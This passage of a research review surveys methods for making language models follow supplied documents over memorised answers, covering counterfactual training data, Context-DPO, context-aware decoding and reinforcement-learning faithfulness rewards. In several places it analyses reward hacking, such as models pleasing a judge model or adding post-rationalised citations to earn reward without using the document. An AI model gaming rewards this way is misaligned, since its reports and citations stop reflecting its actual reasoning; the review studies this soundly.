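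Leaving out the reward's search terms, a correct answer with an average support score of 0.9 earns 1.45. A correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25, less than the 0.45 for a wrong answer whose claims are well supported. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, an answer-only reward gives them all zero advantage. The gated reward can still separate rollouts with supported claims from those with unsupported claims, so the model can learn from the group.

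Removing only the gate raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 12.8%, and removing both faithfulness terms raised it to 28.5%. Accuracy changed by less than half a point in each case, which supports the idea that the answer reward barely distinguishes between responses with and without fabrication.

A document can support a claim without having determined the answer. The model could decide from memory and then search for a source that agrees, as in the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward enforces support for the claims but cannot ensure that the evidence influenced the decision.

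They found the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model. Its fabrication rate rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with the answer-only reward and was 4.3% with the gated reward. They call the problem a structural property of outcome-only training and expect models in other high-stakes fields to need rewards that constrain their reasoning. That is a conjecture, because they tested only medical questions and two sizes of one model family. The arithmetic above suggests that the problem would be smaller in fields where the model knows fewer of the answers.

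### Unfaithful steps behind correct answers

A model that reasons before answering can misread the document and still reach the correct answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines this in small reasoning models. On questions about news articles, a model judge rated 67.4% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as faithful to the article. Every sentence of the reasoning was also faithful in only 6.0% of cases, or 39.1% when counting only the steps that mattered most for the answer.

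They then trained the models using GRPO, rewarding only the final answer, on 8,000 questions with supplied passages. The DeepSeek model's reasoning became less faithful as training went on, even though its answers became more faithful. The evidence is a single set of training curves for one model.

The effect on final answers varied by model. Across five question sets, the DeepSeek model's share of faithful answers rose from 66.2% to 77.3%, while its accuracy score fell from 44.9 to 38.7. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 69.3 to 69.9, but its share of faithful answers fell from 90.1% to 81.8%. As in the distillation experiment by Xu and colleagues, a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed this decline.

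Nie and colleagues also tested whether unfaithful steps matter when the final answer is correct. For each case, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions based on those steps and kept the one that caused the most errors. The DeepSeek model answered 59% of the selected questions unfaithfully, and Qwen3-1.7B answered 49% that way. Because of this selection, the rates overstate how often the models would answer a typical follow-up question unfaithfully. Still, the test shows that some of the steps reflect real misreadings that can cause other errors.

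The study doesn't show that answer-only training made those misreadings worse. After GRPO, the share of faithful answers to the new questions rose from 40.5% to 52.9% for DeepSeek and from 52.3% to 62.2% for Qwen3. But the researchers had chosen the questions that the original models found hardest, so almost any change to the models might have improved the scores. With training that also rewarded faithful steps, the share reached 65.5% for DeepSeek and 68.1% for Qwen3.

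Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a similar problem in tasks without documents. They measured how much a model's reasoning influenced its final answer by cutting the reasoning short at successive points and checking how much the answer's probability changed. After training with an outcome reward, this influence had fallen in 19 of 40 tasks for Qwen2.5-3B. On tasks where the influence ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The model could evidently earn the reward on those tasks without using its written reasoning, much as it can answer a non-context-critical question without using the document.

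### Familiar problems that displace the stated ones

Reasoning models can also replace a condition in the prompt with a more familiar one. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed well-known maths problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and calculated the growth in the Fibonacci rabbit problem.

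To separate this from misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues counted only responses whose early reasoning showed that the model had understood the changed condition. The table gives the percentage of those responses that were correct. The maths problems come from AIME, a US competition.

| Models compared | Maths, standard | Maths, reasoning | Puzzles, standard | Puzzles, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
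| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 59.1 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.7 | 49.1 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 45.1 | 33.3 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on | 57.8 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off and on | 58.6 | 50.5 | 70.1 | 69.4 |

The reasoning versions usually did worse, but the results do not show that reinforcement learning was the cause. In the last three rows, the two columns come from the same model with its reasoning mode off or on, so the difference comes from how the model produced the answer, not from its training. The first two rows compare differently trained models, but reinforcement learning may not be the only difference in their training. Jang and colleagues say they did not identify which part of reinforcement learning might be responsible.

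Outcome rewards could still contribute. On an ordinary maths problem, the familiar method and the stated conditions lead to the same answer, so the reward does not discourage a model from solving the problem it remembers rather than the one it was given. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Shorter reasoning is not a general fix. Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the changed AIME problems from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. The test also covered only maths and puzzles, and reasoning may have the opposite effect on other tasks, as it did for Qwen3-30B in the grading experiment by Lee and colleagues.

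## Training on documents that contradict memory

In all the training described so far, a model could earn full credit by answering from memory whenever its memory agreed with the document. Developers can remove that option by training on documents that contradict the model's memory and treating the document's answer as correct, so that answers from memory are marked wrong.

In ordinary training data, documents may contradict a model's memory too rarely for the model to earn more reward by answering from the document than from memory. Developers can edit documents to create as many contradictions as they need.

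If every training document is edited, a model can still learn the shortcut that the SQuAD results of Goyal and colleagues suggested, which is to avoid familiar answers. If each question instead appears twice, once with the original document and once with an edited copy, a model that always gives or always avoids the memorised answer is right at most half the time, while one that reads the document can be right every time.

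### Supervised training on mixed documents

Longpre and colleagues trained on such a mixture in 2021. They kept the ordinary retrieved passages and added an altered copy of each passage that contained the answer, which enlarged the training set by 25%. This nearly eliminated override. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on test questions whose answers had not appeared in training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, a dataset the model had not trained on. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions. A model that relies less on memory should show this pattern, losing accuracy where it had memorised the right answers and gaining it elsewhere.

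In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) added irrelevant passages to the training mixture. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), teaches a model to prefer a relevant document over its memory, but to answer from memory when the document is irrelevant. The target response depends on the kind of passage and includes a label for the source of the answer.

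| Passage | Target answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The true answer, which the passage supports | From context |
| Counterfactual | The false answer in the passage | From context |
| Irrelevant | The model's own answer before training | Irrelevant context |
| None | The model's own answer before training | Empty context |

Most question-answering datasets use the true answer as the training target whatever the passage contains. Longpre and colleagues found that this can reward the model for ignoring the passage. KAFT avoids this by using the model's earlier answer as the target when the passage is irrelevant, even if that answer is wrong.

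To make counterfactual passages, Li and colleagues prompted T5 to invent a plausible false answer, then replaced every mention of the true answer with it. In one passage, officials met in Russia instead of Hungary to dissolve the Warsaw Pact. They trained two sizes of T5 and three sizes of PaLM, another Google model, and tested them on questions that all five could answer without a document.

After KAFT, the largest PaLM model followed counterfactual passages 24 times as often as it did after standard fine-tuning, with similar accuracy on ordinary passages. Because the rate after KAFT can't exceed 100%, the rate after standard fine-tuning must have been at most about 4%. Most of the gain came from the counterfactual training examples.

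Training on passages that better supported the target answers also helped, even without counterfactual examples. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM followed 15% of counterfactual passages after standard fine-tuning. KAFT without counterfactual examples raised this to 20% with a crude filter that kept any passage containing the answer's words, and to 33% with a stricter filter. Removing TriviaQA, whose passages came from a retrieval system, raised it to 52%. Developers may therefore get some of the benefit of conflict data just by removing examples whose documents do not support the target answer.

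Li and colleagues also tested the models on passages that discuss the right topic but do not answer the question. Fine-tuning only on relevant passages hurt performance most on this test, because the model learned to take an answer from whatever passage it received. KAFT made the largest PaLM model 1.6 times as good at ignoring such passages as it was before fine-tuning, although the counterfactual examples slightly reduced this improvement.

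A model trained on false passages might memorise the falsehoods. To check, the researchers asked the training questions again without a passage and counted how often the model gave the false answer from training. The rate rose from 0.6% to 0.7% for the largest PaLM model and from 6.1% to 7.2% for the smaller T5, the largest increase among the five models. The models had mostly learned to use the passage without memorising its claims.

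These results look better than those of Goyal and colleagues, who found that adding counterfactual passages lowered accuracy on SQuAD. One likely reason is that KAFT mixes counterfactual and ordinary passages in the same format, so a model cannot do well in training simply by avoiding familiar answers. The models and instruction data also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

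### Newer sources of conflict data

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) provide conflict data on a much larger scale in *Faithfulness-QA*, with 99,094 examples made from SQuAD and TriviaQA. They release the data and the software that produced it, but leave training models on the data for future work. The dataset is therefore not yet evidence that more conflict data makes models more faithful.

The software makes the edited passages by entity substitution. Each example includes the original passage, the edited passage and the answer each one supports, so a developer can train on matched pairs.

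Some of the substitutions are crude. One edited passage has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions the Amritsar White Sox. Pronouns that referred to the original person also stay unchanged. Another printed example gives Sri Lanka as the correct answer to a question about a currency, but the edited passage still names the Maldives. This may be a misprint. If the data contains the same mismatch, the example would train a model to give an answer that the passage does not support. In the KAFT experiments, that kind of noise made models ignore passages.

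Ju and colleagues report that all 200 examples in a quality audit passed. Software checked that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable. The audit covered only examples from SQuAD, and they acknowledge that it did not test whether the passages read naturally. They also state that an AI agent carried out the research and wrote the draft, while people supervised and checked the work.

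In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) distil a large model into a smaller one using a small number of matched pairs. GPT-4o-mini edits each passage as little as possible to support a different answer. A filter then keeps the edited passage only if the teacher model gives the new answer and the passage makes that answer more predictable. The second condition removes examples that the teacher could answer without reading the passage.

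Their argument for small edits is geometric. They represent documents as points in a space and consider the boundary where a model is equally likely to give the original or the new answer. If the student and teacher agree on both documents in a pair, each model's boundary must pass between those documents. Let $\alpha$ be the largest distance between the documents in a pair. If every point on either boundary lies within $\epsilon$ of a point where that boundary passes between the documents in some pair, the two boundaries are at most $\alpha + \epsilon$ apart. Smaller edits reduce $\alpha$, which limits how far the student's boundary can be from the teacher's. The bound assumes that the student matches the teacher on every pair, which training may not achieve.

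With 32 pairs, T5 students scored an average of 8.77 points higher on TriviaQA than students distilled only from original passages. This gain is in ordinary accuracy and doesn't show whether memory overrides the document less often. In the distillation experiment by Xu and colleagues, accuracy rose while reading weakened. The gain is still relevant to that experiment because its training used only one document per question.

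### Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues use conflict data for preference tuning. Their method, Context-DPO, gives the model a counterfactual passage, a response that follows it and another that ignores it. The Bobby Moore question described earlier shows how they construct such a pair:

1. Take the true facts from Wikidata and edit the passage so that Moore is a citizen of the United States, not the United Kingdom, and the US head of state is Željko Komšić.
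2. Convert the false facts into sentences with fixed templates and add a conclusion, which gives a "faithful" response ending with Komšić.
3. Do the same with the true facts to get a "stubborn" response ending with Charles III.
4. Train the model with DPO, using the faithful response as the chosen one and the stubborn response as the rejected one.

In the bus fare example, this kind of pair makes a model more likely to use the document. The table gives $P_c$, the percentage of responses with the document's answer, on ConFiQA's single-hop questions. The prompting column gives results for the opinion-and-instruction prompt described below.

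| Model | Original | SFT on faithful responses | Prompting | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61.5 | 63.2 | 77.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 39.4 | 60.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 24.8 | 58.0 | 74.3 |

Llama-2 also gave the memorised answer in only 3.3% of cases, down from 25.6%. Its gains were smaller when a question required several facts. When one of those facts was false, the share of memorised answers fell from 26.8% to 11.3%, but the share matching the document rose only from 45.4% to 54.3%, because responses that matched neither answer increased from 27.8% to 34.4%. Training reduced the model's use of memorised answers more than it improved its ability to work out what the passages implied.

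How the pairs were built may contribute to this. A model could read that Moore is American and then recall that the president is Joe Biden, who held the office when Bi and colleagues created the data. Neither response in the training pair gives this answer, which combines reading with recall, so DPO does not directly discourage it.

The models also improved on tests other than ConFiQA. On Natural Questions passages with substituted answers, the share of Llama-2 responses containing the substituted answer rose from 50.8% to 88.9%. In MQuAKE, each prompt contains a changed fact, given in one sentence, and a question that depends on it. In one example, the changed fact is that Nissan is located in China, and the question is which country is home to the company that made the Nissan 200SX. Accuracy with one worked example in the prompt rose from 67.3% to 72.6% for Llama-2 and from 53.6% to 74.2%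 for Mistral.

These tests cover different questions and formats, but in all of them the model scores higher by accepting a false statement. A later section examines how far such gains transfer.

### Why the rejected response might matter

SFT used the same passages and faithful responses as Context-DPO but raised $P_c$ by less than two points in every model. Bi and colleagues suggest that models don't learn to follow the context in general from SFT, and that they learn this more reliably from comparing two responses, but they did not test this explanation.

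The DPO loss concentrates on the choice between document and memory. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and DPO compares the sums for the two responses. Both responses about Moore start with the same words, up to "United" in the name of his country of citizenship, so the terms for those words cancel. The first remaining term compares "States" with "Kingdom", where the document and memory disagree. SFT, by contrast, also rewards the model for learning the template's wording.

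Here too, SFT can reduce the loss on some answer tokens without the model using the document. The faithful response names Komšić before repeating his name in the conclusion, so during training the model can copy the name from the earlier mention, much as it could infer the later goalscorers from the first one in the earlier example.

But SFT should still teach some reliance on the document. In the bus fare model, the SFT loss for a response $y^+$ that gives the document's £3 fare is

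$$-\log \lambda - \log R(y^+),$$

where $\lambda$ is again the probability of reading and $R(y^+)$ is the probability of that wording when the model reads. The loss falls as $\lambda$ rises, with no rejected response involved. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues both reduced override substantially with supervised training, so a rejected response cannot be necessary in general.

A simpler explanation is that the SFT run was too weak. All its scores on the single-hop questions stayed close to those of the original models, which could result from too low a learning rate or too few updates rather than from a flaw in SFT itself. To separate these explanations, researchers could train with SFT until the faithful responses became as probable as they do under DPO, and then compare override. They could also replace the stubborn response in the DPO pairs with an unrelated wrong answer. If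 DPO worked equally well, its effect would not depend on having the memorised answer in the rejected response.

Bi and colleagues found that Context-DPO raised the probability of the tokens that distinguish the document's answer from the memorised one, as its loss should. They compared the trained models only with the originals, so the measurement does not show whether SFT had failed to do the same.

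### Changing the prompt or the decoding instead

Developers can also make a model rely more on the document without changing its weights. The strongest prompt in the comparison above, from Zhou and colleagues, presents the passage as a statement by someone called Bob, asks what the answer is "in Bob's opinion" and adds an instruction to read the passage. They argue that people can answer factual questions from memory but must listen to a speaker to learn that speaker's opinion. The wording also removes the conflict between truth and faithfulness to the passage, because a model can correctly report that Bob believes something false.

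On Natural Questions with substituted answers, this prompt reduced the $M_R$ of a GPT-3.5 model from 35.2% to 9.1%. When the passages agreed with memory, the model's accuracy was only slightly lower than with an ordinary prompt (90.5% versus 92.1%).

Adding worked examples to the prompt showed most clearly why conflict matters. With ordinary examples, whose passages were true, GPT-3.5's $M_R$ rose from 35.2% to 53.3%. With counterfactual examples, it fell to 7.0%, or 3.0% when combined with the opinion-and-instruction prompt. The model could answer the ordinary examples from memory, which seems to have led it to rely less on the passages. Llama-2 did not get worse with ordinary examples, but counterfactual ones still helped it much more, reducing its $M_R$ from 44.6% to 8.4%.

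Prompting can also help when a passage contains no answer. On about 50 such questions, the opinion-and-instruction prompt raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 correctly declined to answer from 30.6% to 87.8%, but raised Llama-2's rate only from 14.3% to 36.7%. The prompt's effect on override also varied by model. On ConFiQA, it slightly lowered Llama-3's $P_c$, even though Llama-3 gave the memorised answer less often.

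Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, changes how the model chooses each token. The model scores possible next tokens twice, once with the document $d$ and once with only the question $q$. It then chooses from

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid d,q,y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid q,y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, a logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model gives the document's £3 fare a probability of 0.4 with the document and 0.1 without it, and gives the remembered £2 fare 0.6 and 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are $0.4^2/0.1 = 1.6$ and $0.6^2/0.9 = 0.4$, so £3 now has a probability of 80%. Shi and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B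 on altered Natural Questions passages from 9.6% to 37.7%, and on unaltered ones from 23.8% to 34.0%. An 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model, which had already trained on Natural Questions, gained four points on altered passages but lost three on unaltered ones. Scoring every token twice also requires more computation. A later variant, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), aims to prevent the correction from making answers worse.

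Context-DPO needs no special prompt, but its effect is always present, whereas a developer can switch off a prompt or decoding rule when the model should answer from memory. Bi and colleagues did not compare Context-DPO with context-aware decoding, so their results do not show which works better.

### Side effects of Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues conclude that Context-DPO has no negative effect on a model's general abilities and recommend making it a standard part of training. Their evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models chose among true and false answers with no document in the prompt, so the test measures whether they still choose true answers when no document contradicts them.

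The reported average change on the multiple-choice test, across all four models, is no more than 1%. Llama-2 and Mistral did worse on all three of the test's measures, by up to 2.2 points, while Llama-3 and Qwen2 changed by less than a point on each. These losses are small compared with the gains in faithfulness, but a multiple-choice test cannot show whether the models still write good summaries, explanations or code.

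The tests also do not include passages without an answer. Every Context-DPO training passage contains the answer that the model should give. In the KAFT experiments, fine-tuning only on such passages made models more likely to extract answers from irrelevant text, and Context-DPO could have the same effect. One possible remedy, based on KAFT's irrelevant passages, is to add pairs in which the rejected response takes an unsupported answer from the document.

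Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method extensively in typical retrieval systems. Such systems often return several passages, some irrelevant or wrong, whereas ConFiQA's passages always support the expected answer.

The Natural Questions results suggest another possible drawback. Before training, 60.7% of Llama-3's responses contained the passage's false answer and 69.5% contained the true one. These figures add up to 130.2%, so at least 30.2% of responses contained both. Some of these probably reported what the passage said and then corrected it. After Context-DPO, only 8.5% of responses contained the true answer. This counts as an improvement under the scoring, but a user who supplied a mistaken document would be less likely to be warned of the error.

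## Reinforcement learning that rewards use of the document

Reinforcement learning only requires a way to score the model's own responses, so it doesn't need the written pair of responses that Context-DPO uses for every training passage. Researchers have rewarded models for giving the document's answer when it contradicts the model's memory, for writing text that would be improbable without the document, for naming the right passages, and for reasoning in steps that the documents support. A model that can already answer correctly from memory can earn several of these rewards without relying on the document for the answer.

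### The document's answer over the memorised one

For their method, Trustworthy-Alignment, Zhang and colleagues altered Natural Questions passages by entity substitution, let the model respond freely and scored the finished response:

$$r_{\text{trust}} = \begin{cases} +\alpha_0 & \text{if it contains the new answer and not the original} \\ -\alpha_1 & \text{if it contains neither} \\ -\alpha_0 & \text{if it contains the original answer} \end{cases}$$

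Two more reward terms help keep the model's writing from degrading. The first subtracts $\alpha_2 \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{SFT}})$ for each token, where $\pi$ is the token's probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is its probability under the starting model. On average, this penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting model. The KL term penalized repeated short strings, such as line breaks, only slightly and did not stop the model from producing them, so the researchers also subtracted $\alpha_3$ from the reward for any response that collapsed into repetition. They trained with PPO, an algorithm that estimates expected reward with a second network, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward.

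The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the altered passage's answer, with $M_R$ in brackets. It covers only questions that each model could answer correctly without a passage.

| Model | Opinion prompt | SFT | Trustworthy-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.3 (67.0) | 92.3 (1.6) | 82.9 (1.7) |
| Vicuna-7B | 50.8 (31.3) | 93.1 (1.1) | 91.2 (2.0) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 62.2 (24.5) | 92.4 (1.2) | 94.9 (0.7) |

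Both kinds of training nearly eliminated override. In the Context-DPO paper, Bi and colleagues found that SFT on conflict data barely changed the same chat model. The success of SFT here makes it more likely that their SFT run was too weak.

Reinforcement learning generally did less damage than SFT to the models' other abilities. Vicuna's scores on six general benchmarks changed by less than a point, whereas SFT lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 6.2 points. The chat model lost 4.6 points on GSM8K, compared with 7.6 under SFT. SFT also taught a larger chat model to give bare answers without a full stop, while the reinforcement-trained version still wrote full sentences. Reinforcement learning did worse than SFT on the base Llama-2 model, which lost 2.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while SFT left that score unchanged.

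The method had mixed results in tests of generalisation, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generalises well. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions with coherent passages of the kind Xie and colleagues generated. On PopQA, Llama-2-7B chose the passage's answer 81.2% of the time after training, up from 71.4% with the better prompt. Vicuna fell from 79.2% to 66.1% and the chat model from 74.3% to 66.1%. On StrategyQA, Vicuna improved and the chat model got worse. Overall, training did worse than prompting in three of six cases. The PopQA results after training for Vicuna and the chat model are identical to two decimal places on both measures, so one pair may be a copying error.

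The paper also includes a proof that the extra terms do not change which policy is optimal. This claim is doubtful because the KL penalty depends on the policy itself. Under the usual analysis of such penalties, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the document's answer over the memorised one by $e^{2\alpha_0/\alpha_2}$. With invented values of $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, a model that starts by following the passage 10% of the time would end at 86% rather than 100%. The measured $M_R$ suggests that the penalty was too weak to matter much in practice.

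A model cannot guess a randomly chosen name from the question, so it has to get the name from the passage. But it does not have to work out that the name is the answer. A response that copied the whole altered passage would contain the new name and not the old one, so only the KL penalty would discourage it. Like ConFiQA's scoring rule, the reward also penalises a response that gives the passage's answer and then adds the model's own, as GPT-4 tended to do with the opinion prompt.

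As in the puzzle experiments, the model must produce the desired response before training can reinforce it. Llama-2-7B received little reward for roughly its first 2,000 episodes, then improved steeply once it began giving the substituted answers. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached only 24.0%.

### Text that would be improbable without the document

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward a response for becoming more probable when the supporting document is present. If $D$ is the set of supplied documents and $D^+$ contains the ones labelled as supporting the answer, the "evidential contribution" of a response $y$ to question $q$ is

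$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log p(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log p(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}).$$

The second term leaves out the supporting document whose removal lowers the response's probability the most. With a single document $d$, the formula becomes $\log p(y \mid q, d) - \log p(y \mid q)$. The table applies it to the bus fare example, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Response | With document | Without | $\mathcal{E}$ |
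|---|---|---|---|
| £3, from a document that contradicts memory | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| £2, from memory, though the document gives £3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.41 |
| £2, when the document also gives £2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| A fare that the model never memorised | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.50 |

An answer key that follows the document would give the first, third and fourth responses the same reward. Here the third earns almost nothing, because the document hardly changed what the model would have answered. The final reward is

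$$R_{\text{CLR}} = \frac{\mathcal{E}(y)}{\sqrt{T}} \ \text{ if } \mathcal{E}(y) > 1, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The threshold reduces the third reward to zero, so the signal comes from context-critical answers.

The contribution is divided by $\sqrt{T}$ because it is a sum over tokens, which a model can increase by writing more. Without this division, the model soon wrote long, repetitive responses that ran to the maximum length. Dividing by $T$ kept the length fixed but slowed learning. The square root is a compromise that leaves some incentive to write more, since a response four times as long with the same average contribution per token earns twice the reward.

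A model can most easily earn this reward without relying on the document by quoting it. Tan and colleagues found that document numbers and specific details such as dates had some of the highest contributions. A model could recall the £2 fare from memory, write "Document 2 gives the fare as £2", and earn a reward for the words "Document 2". This would encourage the post-rationalised citations that Wallat and colleagues described.

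The reward can also favour a response that faithfully repeats a wrong document. Tan and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid that rescales $R_{\text{CLR}}$ to between 0 and 1 within each group, then sets it to 0 for wrong answers. Like the gated medical reward described earlier, the hybrid can still give rollouts different rewards when all of them are correct.

Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on PRGB, a benchmark that replaces facts with placeholders so that models cannot answer from memory. With reasoning turned on, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.7% after training with an answer reward, 88.1% with $R_{\text{CLR}}$ and 89.4% with the hybrid. They say $R_{\text{CLR}}$ has an advantage of more than three points on PRGB in every comparison, but their results show gains of 0 to 3.6 points over the answer reward.

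Comparing accuracy with and without documents is more informative. The trained 30-billion-parameter model answered 83.8% of questions correctly with documents and 27.9% without, a gap of 55.9 points. The gap was 42.9 points for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. Accuracy without documents stayed roughly stable during training, so forgotten facts do not explain the wider gap. In *MedAgent-R1*, by contrast, answer-only training made a model better at answering without useful evidence.

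PRGB removes the competition from memory, so it does not measure override. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise a correct answer from memory when the document is wrong. The reward also requires extra passes through the model for every response, which slows training.

### Naming the right passages

In *LongRLVR*, Chen and colleagues divide a long document into numbered chunks and have the model list the relevant ones before it answers. The reward compares this list with a key. If $P$ is the share of listed chunks that are relevant and $C$ the share of relevant chunks that the model listed, then

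$$F = \frac{5PC}{4P + C}, \qquad R = r_{\text{ans}} + 0.1\,F + 0.9\,r_{\text{ans}}F,$$

where $r_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer. Rewarding $C$ alone would teach the model to list every chunk. Suppose three chunks are relevant and the model lists four, two of them relevant. Then $F$ is 0.625, and the response earns 1.625 with a correct answer or 0.0625 with a wrong one.

Rewarding the model for naming a passage addresses the weak push towards evidence that Chen and colleagues identified in answer-only training, because the model can earn this reward without finding the other passages. In the earlier three-passage example, the push would be ten times as strong as the answer reward's, even if naming the passage earned only a tenth of what the passage adds to the answer reward.

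On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, answer-only training slightly lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score, from 40.2% to 39.8%. Training with the combined reward instead raised it to 46.5%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also gained about six points each. When the researchers rewarded only the choice of chunks, scores rose quickly and then fell, because that reward did not require a correct answer.

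A remembered answer earns a reward of 1 if the model finds none of the relevant chunks and 2 if it finds all of them. The model must read the document to find the chunks, but it could then answer from memory and get the same reward as if it had used them. The researchers made this less likely by removing, before training each model, the questions it already answered well with the full document. Those probably included many that it could answer from memory. They did not test whether the trained models followed documents that contradicted their memory.

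### Support for each step of reasoning

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studied models that search for documents themselves. Such a model writes down its thoughts, sends a search query, reads the results and repeats this until it answers. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether each thought properly used the results just before it.

They first tested three families of search models trained with rewards for correct answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from several documents, the best of these models used the retrieved information faithfully in only 58.6% of its thoughts. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 and DeSA-7B answered 48.0% and 46.8% of questions correctly, but scored 68.5% and 25.5% for faithfulness. A version of Search-R1 whose training also rewarded tidy formatting was slightly more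 accurate than the original but scored only 24.1% for faithfulness. It often issued its next query without discussing the documents it had just received.

The results show that answer-only training does not guarantee faithful reasoning, but they do not establish that it made these models' reasoning less faithful, because the models were already finished.

The training method, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the reward for a correct answer:

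$$R = r_{\text{ans}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{info}} + 0.02\,r_{\text{think}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{info}}$ measures whether the thoughts use the retrieved text, and $r_{\text{think}}$ measures whether the final answer appears in the thought before it. Claude was too slow and expensive to judge every thought during training, so Zhou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate its judgements. The Qwen model's judgements matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples.

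The version with only the first added term did best. Across seven question sets, it raised Search-R1's accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7% and its faithful use of retrieved information from 60.8% to 69.7%. The accuracy gain is small but appeared in three repeat runs. The faithfulness gain is less certain because the same Qwen judge supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that this judge scores highly.

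When the researchers included the faithfulness reward from the start of training, faithfulness reached 76.6% but accuracy only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, and avoid it by rewarding only correct answers for the first pass through the data and then phasing in the faithfulness reward. But the original Search-R1 was no more accurate, so including the reward from the start may simply have improved the model's use of the documents while lowering its accuracy somewhat.

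A model can easily earn $r_{\text{think}}$ without reading the document, by writing a remembered answer in its thoughts and repeating it at the end. The term $r_{\text{info}}$ is harder to earn, but a model could probably do so by summarising a document in its thoughts and adding that it confirms the remembered answer.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to check each reasoning step against the facts needed to answer the question. The judge marks a step as faithful if it uses only those facts. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, and the needed facts are that Freddie Mercury wrote it and that he died in 1991.

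The method then selects which steps GRPO should reinforce. In the best-performing setting, GRPO makes only the faithful steps more probable when a rollout has a positive advantage, and only the unfaithful steps less probable when the advantage is negative. It therefore does not reinforce unfaithful steps that happen to lead to a correct answer, or penalize faithful steps that come before a final mistake.

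The reward for the outcome depends on how well the model did before training. Let $x_0$ be the share of responses that were correct at that point and $y_0$ the share that were wrong, with the rest being "I don't know" responses to answerable questions. A correct response earns $y_0$, a wrong one costs $x_0$ and an unnecessary "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability $p$ should therefore answer when

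$$p\,y_0 > (1-p)\,x_0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B started at 54.1% correct and 32.8% wrong on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. With those values, it should answer only if it is more than 62% likely to be right.

During training with Gui and colleagues' method, the share of faithful steps in a Qwen2.5-7B model's reasoning rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO with a reward based only on the answer brought no meaningful improvement. Averaged over three question sets, the model gave wrong answers 7.3% of the time with their method and 14.4% with GRPO, with almost the same share correct. The method's checks increased the resources needed for training by less than 15%.

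A judge cannot tell whether the model took the information in a step from the document or from memory. A model that already knows that Mercury died in 1991 can write the required step without using the document. The test sets also leave out many questions that would reveal this reliance on memory. To make questions unanswerable, Gui and colleagues removed a necessary document. For two of the three sets, they then had Qwen2.5-7B try each question 32 times and discarded any question it ever got right. This made sure that "I don't know" was the right response, but it also removed questions for which the model could have supplied the missing information from memory.

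### Synthetic tasks with checkable answers

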